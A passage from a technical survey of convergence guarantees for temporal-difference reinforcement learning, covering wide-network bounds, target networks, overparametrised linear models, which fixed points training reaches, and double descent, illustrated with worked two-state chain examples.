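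This result warrants caution for two reasons. First, Sridhar and Johansen assume that a TD fixed point exists and give no width bound, so they don't show which networks would qualify. Second, their treatment of correlation is flawed. They cut the data into adjacent blocks and state that neighbouring blocks become nearly independent as the blocks get longer, but the first state of each block follows directly from the last state of the previous one, however long the blocks are. The usual fix is to leave gaps between the blocks in the analysis.

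*Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs* (2026) studies problems where the agent can't observe the full state. Its algorithm restarts the environment with probability 1 − γ at each step. The chance of going t steps without a restart is γᵗ, so the influence of past states decays at least that fast in any environment. In a fully observed problem, restarts also make the sampling weights satisfy d = (1 − γ)d₀ + γPᵀd, where d₀ is the distribution of starting states. Every column of A = D(I − γP) then sums to (1 − γ)d₀(s), which is never negative, so the data pass Sutton and colleagues' stability test. The method requires an environment that the learner can restart at will. The algorithm also still projects the weights of every layer into a ball around their initial values.

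### What to check before relying on a theorem

Every theorem in the table applies only to on-policy data, because the distance argument requires x and x′ to have the same distribution. None of them covers a program that learns from stored transitions collected by older policies.

The true value function must also be within reach. In the wide limit, Cai and colleagues' network can reach only functions within a distance B of its initial predictions, measured in the tangent kernel's norm. If those predictions are 0, fitting values v at a set of inputs requires the weights to move by at least √(vᵀK⁻¹v). For two inputs 10° apart, this distance is 1.4 if both values are 1, but 7.6 if the values are 1 and −1. Keeping the error term B^(5/2)/m^(1/4) constant requires the width m to grow like B¹⁰, so the second pair of values needs about 16 million times the width of the first. A value function that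 changes sharply between similar states, such as the last safe position before a cliff and the first unsafe one, can therefore require a much wider network for the same error term.

As Cayci and colleagues point out, the kernel's functions can approximate any continuous function on a compact state space, but the bound ν they need may grow as the approximation improves. If the true function is outside the class that the bound allows, Cai and colleagues' guarantee permits an error of up to 1/(1 − γ) times the best approximation error, or 100 times that error at γ = 0.99.

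The network's scaling matters for the same reason. Tian et al. and Ke et al. both define networks that divide by √m after every hidden layer and again at the output. With one hidden layer, moving the weights a fixed distance then changes each prediction by at most order 1/√m, so a very wide network could hardly learn anything inside the ball. The extra factor is probably a mistake, since the experiments in Ke et al. divide by √m only once, and the table uses the usual scaling.

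The required widths are far larger than those of networks in use. The least demanding bound in the table is Cayci and colleagues' limit per neuron. An easy case for it has four input dimensions, γ = 0.9, ν = 1, R just above 1 and a 5% chance of failure. No true value can then exceed 0.5 in magnitude, so a network that predicts 0 everywhere has an error of at most 0.5. For ε = 0.1, their formula requires about 1.3 billion neurons and guarantees an error no better than 3ε = 0.3. The networks that Yin and colleagues trained had hidden layers of 512 to 1,024 neurons. The formula gives a sufficient width, so training may need far fewer neurons.

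One reply is that these theorems are meant to establish a mechanism, not to describe practice. Ke and colleagues offer some experimental support. They trained two-layer networks of different widths on standard control tasks, and the wider ones converged faster and to smaller TD errors. However, they used one-hot inputs for the discrete tasks, so different state–action pairs had orthogonal input vectors. In a two-layer network where only the hidden weights are trained, an update at one input does not change the predictions at orthogonal inputs. The discrete-task experiments were therefore close to training a table, the easiest case.

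Nonlinear TD learning can diverge even on-policy, but the theorems show that enough width prevents this for value functions within the network's reach, in some cases without any projection. This mechanism depends on the data as much as on the width, so it can't explain why DQN, which learns off-policy from its own stored experience, never diverged without bound in van Hasselt and colleagues' Atari runs.

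## Freezing the target to recover a regression problem

To stabilise training on off-policy data, algorithms such as DQN usually compute their targets with a target network, a copy of the value network that they refresh only periodically. Between refreshes the labels are fixed, so training is ordinary regression and the supervised proof applies.

### One regression per round

Each round starts by copying the current parameters θ into the target parameters θ̄. The program then takes m gradient steps on the squared error with the fixed labels r(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s) f(s′; θ̄). (In this section, m is the number of steps per round, not the number of neurons.) With m = 1, this is ordinary TD learning.

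Let e be the error relative to the true values at the start of a round. By the Bellman equation, the labels differ from the true values by γPe. The gap between predictions and labels starts at (I − γP)e and then decays as in supervised regression. If the tangent kernel K is constant and the round lasts for a time τ, which is roughly m times the step size α, the error at the end is

e_new = γPe + exp(−KDτ)(I − γP)e.

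If K is positive definite and every state receives some updates, the second term vanishes as τ grows. Fitted value iteration is the limit in which the program solves each regression fully. For a model that can fit every state, each round then gives

e_new = γPe.

This is the same error update that the Bellman operator gives for a table. It no longer depends on the kernel or the sampling weights, and each round multiplies the largest error over all states by at most γ.

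### The two-state chain with frozen targets

The two-parameter model of the chain predicts w for state 1 and 2w + u for state 2. With γ = 0.9 and half the updates on each state, plain TD diverged. Solving each round fully in the same setting gives the errors below.

| Rounds | Error, state 1 | Error, state 2 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 500 |
| 1 | 18 | 18 | 648 |
| 2 | 16.2 | 16.2 | 525 |
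| 10 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 97 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Training can converge without completing each regression. For the chain's kernel, the round formula implies that training converges whenever a round lasts longer than about 0.88 units of time. The next table gives the long-run factor by which the error changes over 10 units of training time.

| Time between refreshes | Factor per 10 units of time |
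|---|---|
| 0 (plain TD) | 2.12 |
| 0.5 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.98 |

Very long rounds waste time, because they go on fitting labels that are themselves still wrong. The best interval here is about 6.

The one-parameter model that predicts w and 2w still diverges when the target is frozen. Both labels equal 1.8w, and the best fit to them is a new w 1.08 times the old one. w therefore keeps growing with each target update, even if every regression is solved fully.

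### A certificate without the kernel

For plain on-policy TD, the quantity used to prove progress contains K⁻¹, so it changes whenever the kernel does. Freezing the target removes this problem if the data cover every state. Solving a round fully then takes the error from e to γPe however the kernel changes during the round, as long as the kernel's smallest eigenvalue stays above a positive constant. We can therefore prove progress using the largest error over all states, which does not involve the kernel.

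The weights must still stay close to their initial values over all rounds together. When round j begins, the gap between predictions and labels is (γP)ʲ times the initial gap, so it shrinks at least as fast as γʲ. The bounds on how far the weights move in each round then form a geometric series, whose sum is of order 1/(1 − γ) times the bound for one regression. In Du and colleagues' supervised proof, this bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the width. Applying their argument to every round in turn therefore multiplies the required width by about 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 at γ = 0.9 and 10,000 at γ = 0.99. This sketch assumes that updates are averaged over all states and that each regression is solved almost completely.

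In the chain, the first round moves (w, u) from (10, 0) to (18, −18), a distance of 19.7, although the correct parameters (0, 0) are only 10 away.

### Optimisation force and target force

*TD Convergence* (Asadi, Sabach and colleagues, 2023) describes training with a target network as minimising a function H(θ̄, w) over the online parameters w while the target parameters θ̄ stay fixed. After each minimisation, w becomes the new θ̄. Convergence depends on two opposing forces. The optimisation force pulls w towards the minimum for the current labels, and the target force measures how much those labels change when θ̄ changes.

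On the one-parameter chain with equal sampling, the optimisation and target forces are in the ratio 5 to 5.4, which gives the growth factor of 1.08. The growth comes from state 1, where the optimisation force is 1 and the target force is 1.8. In state 2 they are 4 and 3.6. If a fraction p of the updates fall on state 1, the optimisation force is larger overall exactly when p is below one third. Plain TD has the same limit, so for this model freezing the target does not widen the range of safe sampling distributions. Equal sampling does become safe if state 2 ends the episode with a probability above 11%.

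The general theorem uses two constants. F_w is a lower bound on how fast the gradient of H with respect to w changes as w moves. F_θ is an upper bound on how fast the same gradient changes as θ̄ moves. If F_θ < F_w, training converges to a TD fixed point, and each fully solved round multiplies the distance to it by at most η = F_θ/F_w. For m gradient steps per round with step size 1/L, where L is the largest rate at which the gradient changes with w, the squared factor per round is at most

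(1 − F_w/L)ᵐ (1 − η²) + η².

Lee and He earlier treated each unfinished regression as an exact solution plus an error, so their analysis only shows that the final parameters end up near the fixed point. Asadi and colleagues' bound has no leftover error. It also covers other losses, such as the Huber loss with a ridge penalty, provided that H is strongly convex in w.

The theorem cannot explain why freezing makes a divergent run converge, because its condition already guarantees convergence for m = 1. The bound also guarantees faster convergence when refreshes are more frequent. With F_w/L = 0.1 and η = 0.9, one round of ten steps guarantees a factor of 0.936, while ten rounds of one step guarantee 0.909.

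The strong convexity assumption also excludes overparametrised models. If a linear model has more parameters than states, some directions in parameter space change no prediction, so F_w is zero. On the two-parameter chain, F_w ≈ 0.086 is just above zero, but F_θ ≈ 3.2 is far too large for the theorem to apply, even though fitted value iteration converges. For linear models with linearly independent features, Asadi and colleagues give a sharper convergence test when each round is solved fully: all eigenvalues of (ΦᵀDΦ)⁻¹γΦᵀDPΦ, where Φ contains the features, must lie inside the unit circle. The two-parameter chain passes, with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0. Asadi and colleagues leave the extension to neural networks open.

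### Partly solved regressions

In practice, programs refresh the target long before the regression is finished. Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023), in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, analyse this case by combining the m steps of a round into one update of the target parameters. They bound the factor by which the expected update changes the distance to a fixed point:

C = q J_TD + (1 + q) J_fit, with q = |1 − αλ|ᵐ⁻¹.

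J_TD is the largest factor for a single TD step, J_fit is the largest factor for a fully solved round, and λ is the curvature of the regression loss in its worst direction. If αλ lies between 0 and 2, q shrinks as m grows, and C approaches J_fit. A round can therefore contract even when a single TD step expands, provided that J_fit is below 1 and

m > 1 + log[(1 − J_fit)/(J_TD + J_fit)] / log(1 − αλ),

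where λ is now the smallest curvature and α is small enough for gradient descent. Take J_fit = 0.85, J_TD = 1.5 and α = 0.1. The bound requires 28 steps per round if λ = 1 and 275 if λ = 0.1. For nonlinear models, the constants come from derivatives averaged along straight lines to the fixed point, and the guarantee holds only while training stays in a region where C is below 1. With a constant step size, sampling noise also keeps the parameters at a typical distance from the fixed point that shrinks with α.

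If the step size decays to zero while m stays fixed, target networks do not improve stability. In that limit, m tiny steps amount to one TD step of m times the size. On the two-parameter chain, a round has to last about 0.88 units of time, which takes roughly 88 steps at α = 0.01 and 880 at α = 0.001.

Fellows and colleagues tested the effect on Baird's counterexample with α = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. Training diverged with 1, 5 or 10 steps per round and converged with 500 or more. These results fit the round formula, which gives a threshold of about 77 steps for the version of the example with eight weights.

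Their most ambitious claim is that, with an added regularisation term, tuning α and m can stabilise training for any environment, data distribution or function approximator. The one-parameter chain is a counterexample. The term vanishes whenever the online and target parameters agree, so it leaves the TD fixed points unchanged. With equal sampling, a fully solved regularised round multiplies w by 1 + 0.2/h, where h is the curvature of the regularised regression. Gradient descent can solve that regression only if h is positive, which makes the factor greater than 1. For small step sizes, an unfinished round multiplies w by a factor between 1 and this value, so w diverges in both cases.

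### Adding overparametrisation

Che and colleagues show what changes when a linear model is overparametrised. Suppose the data contain outgoing transitions from k distinct state–action pairs, and the model has d > k parameters. Let M be the k × d matrix of these pairs' features, N the matrix of the average features of the pairs that follow them, R the vector of rewards and D the diagonal matrix of sampling weights. (M is no longer the stability matrix.) The update is

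θ ← θ − αMᵀD[Mθ − (R + γNθ̄)],

with θ̄ refreshed every m steps.

If θ starts at zero, it remains a linear combination of the feature vectors in M throughout training. The predictions for the next pairs are then NM†Mθ, where M† is the pseudo-inverse of M. Each row of NM† therefore describes how the model extrapolates from the pairs it trains on to a pair whose value it needs for a target. Che and colleagues prove that training converges for a small enough α and a large enough m if the feature vectors in M are linearly independent and some submultiplicative norm of NM† is at most 1.

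For the maximum norm, the condition is that the absolute values in each row of NM† sum to at most 1. Then no bootstrapped prediction can be larger in magnitude than the largest trained prediction. If the data cover every state–action pair, NM† is the transition matrix, whose rows sum to 1, so the condition holds.

The proof uses the same round formula, with NM† in place of P. A round contracts if the unfinished part of the regression, (I − αMMᵀD)ᵐ, has a norm below (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). This means reducing the gap to the labels by a factor of 19 at γ = 0.9, or 199 at γ = 0.99. With the maximum norm, it is enough to take m at least

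1 + ⌈ log[(1 − γ)/((1 + γ)√k)] / log(1 − αλ) ⌉,

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of MMᵀD. The two-parameter chain has d = k, but its feature vectors are independent, which is what this step of the proof needs. At α = 0.1, the formula requires 383 steps per round. Solving the round formula directly shows that 10 are enough, so the guaranteed interval is a poor guide to the best one.

Neither a target network nor enough parameters to fit every state guarantees convergence alone. The one-parameter chain has a target network but too few parameters, and it diverges even when every round is solved fully. The two-parameter chain can fit every state, but without a target network it diverges when more than about 38% of the updates fall on state 1. With a target network, it converges for every mixture of updates that includes both states, provided m is large enough.

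Che and colleagues compared methods on Baird's counterexample with γ = 0.95 and uniform sampling. For each method, they report the factor by which one update multiplies the error in the long run. The last column converts this factor into a number of updates.

| Method | Factor per update | Updates per tenfold change |
|---|---|---|
| TD | 1.12 | 20 (growth) |
| TD with target network | 1 − 0.0038 | about 600 |
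| Residual minimisation | 1 − 0.000019 | about 120,000 |
| GTD2, a gradient-TD method | 1 − 0.0000045 | about 510,000 |

These rates depend on the step sizes and refresh interval that Che and colleagues chose, but differences this large support their claim that freezing the target avoids divergence without being as slow as the other stable methods.

### When the data have gaps

The condition on NM† matters when some next states have no outgoing transitions in the data. Suppose the dataset contains only the transition from state 1 to state 2. The two-parameter model then has more parameters than it needs, with M = (1, 0) and N = (2, 1), so NM† = 2. Training never changes u, so if u starts at 0, the model's prediction for state 2 is always twice its prediction for state 1. Each fully solved round multiplies w by 1.8, so training diverges unless w starts at 0. Adding a single transition from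 state 2 to itself prevents the divergence, because training can then correct the prediction for state 2 that it bootstraps from.

Che and colleagues build this repair into the data. They use whole trajectories, so every state–action pair that supplies a target also receives updates, except possibly the last pair in each trajectory. To cover that pair, they add a transition from it to itself with zero reward. Because the behaviour policy chose the actions in the data, the learner also has to reweight each transition by the ratio of the target policy's probability of the next action to the behaviour policy's. For each starting pair, it normalises these weights to sum to 1. The rows of NM† then sum to 1, and training converges without further conditions on the task or the features.

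The experiment used trajectories from a random policy in a four-room grid world to evaluate a policy chosen by a human player. Raw ratios led to divergence, because a few large weights can make a row sum exceed 1. Normalised ratios drove the Bellman error on the data to zero. So did drawing the next action from the evaluated policy, although the general theorem guarantees this only if the norm condition holds.

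The added self-transition is harmless when an episode really ends, since no reward follows, but it is wrong when a trajectory was merely cut short. If state 2 of the chain gave a reward of 1 at every step, its true value would be 10, whereas the learner would estimate it as 0 from a trajectory cut off on arrival there. More trajectories cut at the same point would not correct this error, so a method that is guaranteed to converge can still converge to the wrong value.

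### One linear system, different update rules

TD learning, partly solved rounds and fully solved rounds look like the same method with 1, m or infinitely many steps per target. It is tempting to conclude that more steps always make training more stable. Wu, Greenwald and Parr (2025), in *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, show that this is wrong. For linear models, all three methods try to solve the same equations, Gθ = b, where

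G = ΦᵀD(I − γP)Φ and b = ΦᵀDr.

Every refresh changes the parameters by B(b − Gθ), and only the matrix B differs. Numerical analysts call B a preconditioner. With Σ = ΦᵀDΦ, it is

- αI for TD learning,
- α[I + (I − αΣ) + … + (I − αΣ)ᵐ⁻¹] for m steps per round,
- Σ⁻¹ for fully solved rounds, if Σ is invertible.

Convergence depends on the eigenvalues of I − BG. Changing B can therefore stabilise an unstable iteration or destabilise a stable one. Wu and colleagues give an example of each with three state–action pairs, two features and γ = 0.8. In one, TD learning converges for small step sizes, but fully solved rounds overshoot, and in the long run the error changes sign and grows by about 1.1% each round. In the other, TD learning diverges, but each fully solved round shrinks the error by about 5%.

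Both examples have fewer features than pairs. If the pairs' feature vectors are linearly independent, fully solved rounds always converge, because the nonzero eigenvalues of I − BG on the predictions' error are those of γP. With overparametrisation, enough steps per target therefore do make training stable, at least when the data cover every pair.

Wu and colleagues also correct several earlier results. Che and colleagues originally required all eigenvalues of a d × d update matrix to lie inside the unit circle. This is impossible when d > k, because some directions in parameter space never change and give an eigenvalue of exactly 1. The current version of their paper uses a k × k matrix instead. Xiao and colleagues' condition for overparametrised TD learning is neither necessary nor sufficient, because its proof treats eigenvalues with positive real parts as if they were positive numbers.

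Asadi and colleagues' eigenvalue test is sufficient but not necessary for convergence. In the one-parameter chain, the eigenvalue is 1 when exactly one third of the updates fall on state 1. The test then fails, but w stays where it started, which technically counts as convergence. This case also refutes Ghosh and Bellemare's claim that independent features make a TD fixed point unique, since every w is a fixed point here.

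Wu and colleagues appear to be mistaken in warning that, with redundant features, many steps per target can cause divergence. Their reason is that part of B grows without limit as m increases, but it grows only in directions that change no prediction on the data. Since b − Gθ is always a combination of the data's feature vectors, it has no component in those directions, and the growing part of B never affects the update.

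### Infinitely wide networks

St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026), in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, carry the frozen-target calculation over to infinitely wide ReLU networks of any depth. They assume deterministic transitions and allow the training batch to change over time. Suppose training on a batch X with fixed labels y begins at time t₀. At a later time t, the prediction for any input x is

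Q_t(x) = Q₀(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ [I − exp(−(t − t₀)K(X, X))] (y − Q₀(X)),

where Q₀ is the network's function at time t₀. On the batch itself, the prediction moves exponentially towards its label. For other inputs, K(x, X) determines how much of the change carries over. The labels may come from a network frozen several batches earlier, as in DQN. A program can evaluate the whole training history by adding up one stored term per batch, without ever building a network.

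The formula is exact for each batch in the infinite-width limit, but it does not by itself guarantee that the rounds converge. It also applies to datasets with gaps, where bootstrapped values can grow from round to round. It assumes that the kernel stays constant over a finite training time, so it does not establish a width at which a real network would follow it indefinitely.

St-Arnaud and colleagues tested the formula in DoorKey, a grid world where the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They added rewards for the intermediate steps and used the formula in place of a network in deep Q-learning. To keep training stable, they held the stored data fixed between collection phases and restarted a decreasing step-size schedule after each phase. The training loss jumped whenever new data arrived, then quickly fell back to nearly zero. This low loss shows that each regression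 fit its frozen labels, but the learned values could still be wrong.

A second experiment used the formula to guide exploration. An optimisation solver searched for state–action pairs with extreme predicted values and added them to an ordinary learner's data. On an 8 × 8 grid, the average score after 1,000 learning steps rose from 0.0 to 0.10 for DQN and from 0.74 to 1.02 for a variant with a softmax in its Bellman operator. This is evidence that the predictions help find informative data, but it doesn't test whether a trained network follows the formula.

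### Does freezing only change the path?

One objection to target networks is that they stabilise training without changing the solution it reaches, so they can't improve a poor one. This is correct for linear models. Wu and colleagues' equations Gθ = b do not depend on how often the target is refreshed, and Che and colleagues prove that, with zero initialisation, their method has the same limit as overparametrised TD learning when TD converges.

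How much the objection matters depends on the data. When the data cover every state and the model can fit them all, the true value function is the only fixed point, and the only difficulty is converging to it. Plain TD learning diverges on the chain and on Baird's example, while a target network with long enough rounds converges from any starting point. The sampling weights affect only the speed of convergence, so the learner doesn't need emphatic weights or any other correction of the state distribution.

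Freezing the target makes learning slow. Even a perfect regression guarantees only that the largest error falls to at most γ times its previous value each round, so at γ = 0.99 a tenfold reduction can take 230 rounds. Each round must also be long enough to remove most of the slowest-shrinking part of the gap between predictions and labels, which takes longest when the kernel's smallest eigenvalue is small.

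## Working out which solution is reached and how well it predicts

We can know that training converges without knowing what the model has learned. When some states appear in the data only as next states, many value functions can satisfy the Bellman equation on every transition. The update rule and the starting point then determine which one training reaches.

### Two solutions with zero Bellman error

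Xiao and colleagues worked out both solutions for linear models whose parameters start at zero. As in the analysis of target networks, the rows of M are the feature vectors of the k states with outgoing transitions, the rows of N are the average feature vectors of their next states, and R contains the rewards. The Bellman equation on the data is

Mθ = R + γNθ.

Residual minimisation converges to

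θ_RM = (M − γN)†R,

where † marks the pseudo-inverse. TD learning, when it converges, reaches

θ_TD = M†(I − γW)⁻¹R, with W = NM†.

The difference comes from the directions in which each method can move the weights. Residual minimisation moves them along combinations of the vectors φ(s) − γφ(s′), where φ(s) is the feature vector of state s and φ(s′) is the average feature vector of its next states. If the weights start at zero, residual minimisation reaches the solution with the smallest norm, as gradient descent does in regression.

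TD updates combine only the vectors φ(s). As with target networks, the predictions for the next states are therefore Wz, where z = Mθ contains the predictions for the sampled states. The Bellman equation becomes z = R + γWz. Solving it for z and setting θ = M†z gives the TD formula.

Suppose the data contain a single transition with reward 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the two states have features (1, 0) and (0, 1). Then M − γN = (1, −0.9) and W = 0.

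| | TD learning | Residual minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Value of state 1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Value of state 2 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Bellman error on the data | 0 | 0 |
| Squared norm of θ | 1 | 0.55 |

TD learning leaves the prediction for state 2 at 0. Residual minimisation splits the correction between the two states, because lowering the prediction for state 2 also reduces the mismatch. If the episode ends at state 2, TD learning is exactly right. It predicts the value of state 1 more accurately than residual minimisation whenever the true value of state 2 is above about −0.25. If every later reward is also 1, both true values are 10 and both methods are far off.

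The two solutions differ only because state 2 has no outgoing transition. Adding a transition from state 2 to itself with reward 0 makes both methods predict 1 and 0. More generally, if every next state also has outgoing transitions and the sampled feature vectors are linearly independent, then N = PM, where P contains the transition frequencies in the data. Both formulas then reduce to M†(I − γP)⁻¹R.

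### How the model fills the gaps

The extrapolation that W describes can produce absurd values, such as negative values when the only reward is positive. The two-parameter chain predicts w for state 1 and 2w + u for state 2. Suppose the data contain only one transition, from state 1 to state 2 with reward 1, and no reward follows. The true values are then 1 and 0, but W = 2, so the TD formula gives −1.25 for state 1 and −2.5 for state 2. These values still satisfy the Bellman equation, since 1 − 0.9 × 2.5 = −1.25.

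TD learning diverges on this chain, so it never reaches this solution. Xiao and colleagues propose a stable alternative that projects the next states' feature vectors onto the span of M and then runs residual minimisation. This method always converges, and it has the same solution as TD learning when TD learning converges. On this chain it converges to −1.25 and −2.5, so it doesn't diverge but still extrapolates badly. Ordinary residual minimisation gives −0.55 and −1.72, which are also wrong.

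Xiao and colleagues also bound the average squared value error of the TD solution. One term accounts for sampling noise in the observed transitions and grows like 1/(1 − γ)⁴. Another accounts for the part of the best parameter vector that lies outside the span of M, and grows like 1/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99 these factors are 100 million and 10,000. The bound requires the spectral norm of W to be at most 1, which can fail even without gaps in the data. When the data cover both states of the chain, W is the transition matrix, whose spectral norm is √2, so the bound does not apply even when the values are stored in a table.

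To test these ideas on neural networks, they treated the last layer as a linear model and added two penalties. One discourages last-layer weights outside the span of the data's features, and the other pushes the features towards being orthogonal. They trained on fixed data from random policies in four control tasks, with 100 runs each. With the penalties, residual minimisation caught up with TD learning on two tasks, Acrobot and Reacher. On Cartpole it did better than TD learning even without them. They added both penalties together, so the experiments don't show how much of the usual gap between the two methods comes from the different spans.

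### The same calculation for wide networks

Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, derive the corresponding formula for infinitely wide networks. If TD learning converges, the final prediction for any input x is

f(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) [K(X, X) − γK(X′, X)]⁻¹ (r + γf₀(X′) − f₀(X)),

where X contains the sampled state–action pairs, X′ the next pairs, f₀ is the initial network and K is its tangent kernel. When f₀ is zero everywhere, this is the linear TD solution with the network's initial gradients as features.

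When f₀ is random, the learned values remain partly random wherever the data do not determine them. Suppose that, in the example with one transition and features (1, 0) and (0, 1), the two parameters start as independent standard normal draws. The prediction for state 2 keeps its initial variance of 1 because TD learning never changes it. The prediction for state 1 ends with variance 0.81, even though every run ends with zero TD error.

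Disagreement between separately trained networks can therefore reveal gaps in the data. Zanger and colleagues obtain the same signal without training an ensemble. They fix a random network g and define artificial rewards g(s, a) − γg(s′, a′), for which g is the correct value function. A second network learns from these rewards by TD learning and can recover g only where the data suffice. In the infinite-width limit, half the expected squared difference between the two networks equals the variance of an ensemble.

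They tested this on a grid task in which the agent can reject goals it expects to handle badly. On the largest grids, their method scored 6.7, about the same as the 6.5 scored by an ensemble of 35 networks. An agent that rejected goals at random scored 3.4. The variance still does not estimate the error. If the true value of state 2 in the example is 10, the networks' predictions for it cluster around 0 with a standard deviation of only 1.

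### How extra parameters affect the speed of training

Thomas (2022), in *On the role of overparameterization in off-policy Temporal Difference learning*, calculates how linear TD learning depends on ρ, the number of parameters per state–action pair. The analysis makes four assumptions:

- the features are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1,
- the learner samples all pairs equally often,
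- the numbers of parameters and pairs both go to infinity at a fixed ratio ρ,
- the environment is so well connected that the next pair hardly depends on the current one, as in a random walk on a dense random graph.

In regression with such features, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the update matrix is (1 − √ρ)² and the largest is (1 + √ρ)². TD learning has the same two eigenvalues as long as ρ is below 1/γ². Above that threshold, its smallest nonzero eigenvalue becomes

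(1 − γ)(ρ − 1/γ).

At γ = 0.9 the threshold is about 1.23 parameters per pair. With ρ = 2, the smallest eigenvalue for TD learning is 0.1 × (2 − 1.11) ≈ 0.089, compared with 0.172 for regression. The ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue determines the speed of training at the best constant step size. This ratio is 66 for TD learning and 34 for regression, so reducing the slowest part of the error tenfold takes about 75 steps for TD learning, compared with 39 for regression.

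| Parameters per pair, ρ | Smallest eigenvalue, regression | Smallest eigenvalue, TD | Eigenvalue ratio, regression | Eigenvalue ratio, TD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.086 | 0.086 | 34 | 34 |
| 1.1 | 0.0024 | 0.0024 | 1,760 | 1,760 |
| 2 | 0.172 | 0.089 | 34 | 66 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 0.89 | 3.7 | 19 |
| 100 | 81 | 9.9 | 1.5 | 12 |

As ρ grows, the ratio falls to 1 in regression but only to 1/(1 − γ) in TD learning, which is 10 here and 100 at γ = 0.99. The error that shrinks most slowly is one that is the same for every pair. If all predictions are too high by 1, all targets are too high by γ, so the update corrects only a fraction 1 − γ of the error. A table has the same problem, and adding parameters doesn't solve it.

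The formula is fairly accurate even when its assumptions don't hold. Thomas found that it predicted the smallest eigenvalue to within 2% on a grid of four connected rooms, where the next state depends strongly on the current one. An approximate version for unequal sampling also matched the results on a similar grid where some pairs were 2,000 times as common in the data as others.

The largest eigenvalue also matters because it limits the step size. It grows with ρ, and ρ rises during training if the policy becomes more deterministic and visits fewer pairs, so a step size that is safe during early exploration can cause divergence later. With 1,000 parameters and a step size of 0.2, for example, Thomas's condition requires the data to cover at least 214 pairs.

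### Double descent and a second peak

The interpolation threshold is the model size at which a perfect fit first becomes possible. In the random-feature model it lies at ρ = 1, where the smallest eigenvalue is zero. In regression, test error often falls as a model grows, rises near this threshold and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains this with least squares. At the threshold there is only one perfect fit, and because some eigenvalues are almost zero, matching noise in the labels can require very large weights. Beyond the threshold there are many perfect fits, and gradient descent starting from zero weights converges to the one with the smallest weights.

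Double descent isn't specific to neural networks. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows it in a linear model and traces it back to three decades before it got its current name. Double descent may also matter little in practice. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that it generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models, possibly because practices such as early stopping suppress it.

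In TD learning, Thomas found the usual peak at ρ = 1 when training stops after a fixed number of steps, since convergence is slowest there. A second peak, just below the threshold, remains even after unlimited training. To see where it comes from, suppose that every reward is 1 and that both the data and the policy visit all pairs equally often. Thomas's approximation for the mean squared Bellman error at the TD fixed point then simplifies to

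(1 − ρ) / (1 − γρ)², for ρ below 1.

The numerator is the share of the squared target that the features cannot represent, and it shrinks as the model gains parameters. The denominator reflects the size of the target. With few features, the predictions are much too small, so the bootstrapped targets are small too. As the model improves, the targets grow, and for a while they grow faster than the unrepresented share shrinks. With γ = 0, the target is just the reward, and the peak disappears.

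The same assumptions give the mean squared value error, which is the average squared distance from the true value of 10. The table uses γ = 0.9.

| Parameters per pair, ρ | Squared Bellman error | Squared value error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 83 |
| 0.89 | 2.78 | 33 |
| 0.99 | 0.84 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The Bellman error nearly triples before it falls, while the predictions get closer to the truth throughout. At γ = 0.99, the error peaks at about 25. The peak depends on the average reward. Thomas confirmed this on a grid world at γ = 0.98, where the peak appeared when the average reward was 0.07 but not when it was 0.02.

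### The role of unvisited states

Thomas's second peak occurs even when the data cover every pair. *On Double Descent in Reinforcement Learning with LSTD and Random Features* (Brellmann, Berthier and colleagues, 2023) reports a different peak that depends on gaps in the data. The paper studies least-squares TD (LSTD), which solves the equations for the TD fixed point directly instead of taking many small steps. The model is a two-layer network whose hidden layer keeps its random initial weights, and a penalty on the squared output weights keeps the equations solvable. The data are on-policy, and the numbers of parameters and distinct visited states go to infinity at a fixed ratio.

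They derived formulas for two errors. The training error is the squared Bellman error on the observed transitions, and the true Bellman error covers all states, weighted by how often the policy visits them. In one experiment, the data from a simulated taxi task covered 310 of 356 states. With a very small penalty, the training error fell almost to zero at one parameter per visited state and stayed there as parameters were added. The true Bellman error peaked at the same point and then fell, so the peak could not be detected from the training error.

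As in regression, a near-perfect fit at the threshold can require large weights whose effects cancel on the visited states but not on unvisited ones. Two changes removed the peak in Brellmann and colleagues' experiments.

- A stronger penalty on the weights smoothed the peak out. The penalty matters less as the number of parameters grows, and in the limit of infinitely many parameters per visited state it no longer affects the true Bellman error.
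- Visiting more states shrank the peak. In an artificial environment with 500 states, it diminished as coverage rose from 86% to 99.8% and was gone at 100%.

Changing the discount factor from 0 to 0.99 had little effect on this peak, which also distinguishes it from the one just below the threshold. The value error shows a similar double descent.

There is much less evidence for neural networks that learn a policy. Veselý, Todorov and Sabatelli (2025), in *On The Presence of Double-Descent in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained five network sizes on Frozen-Lake, a small grid world, and measured the entropy of the policy, or the randomness of its actions. Small networks became almost deterministic within 2,000 episodes, while the largest stayed random for much longer before their entropy fell. They interpret this as double descent. But entropy doesn't measure how well a policy performs in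 new situations, and a fall in entropy may only mean that the policy has settled on particular actions. Veselý and colleagues leave tests of generalisation to future work.

### Bellman error as a proxy for value error

As the two-state chain showed, a value function with zero training error can still be wrong on the training states. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons for this.

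The first is cancellation. If Δ(s) is the value error at s, meaning the prediction minus the true value, the Bellman error is

ε(s) = Δ(s) − γE[Δ(s′) | s].

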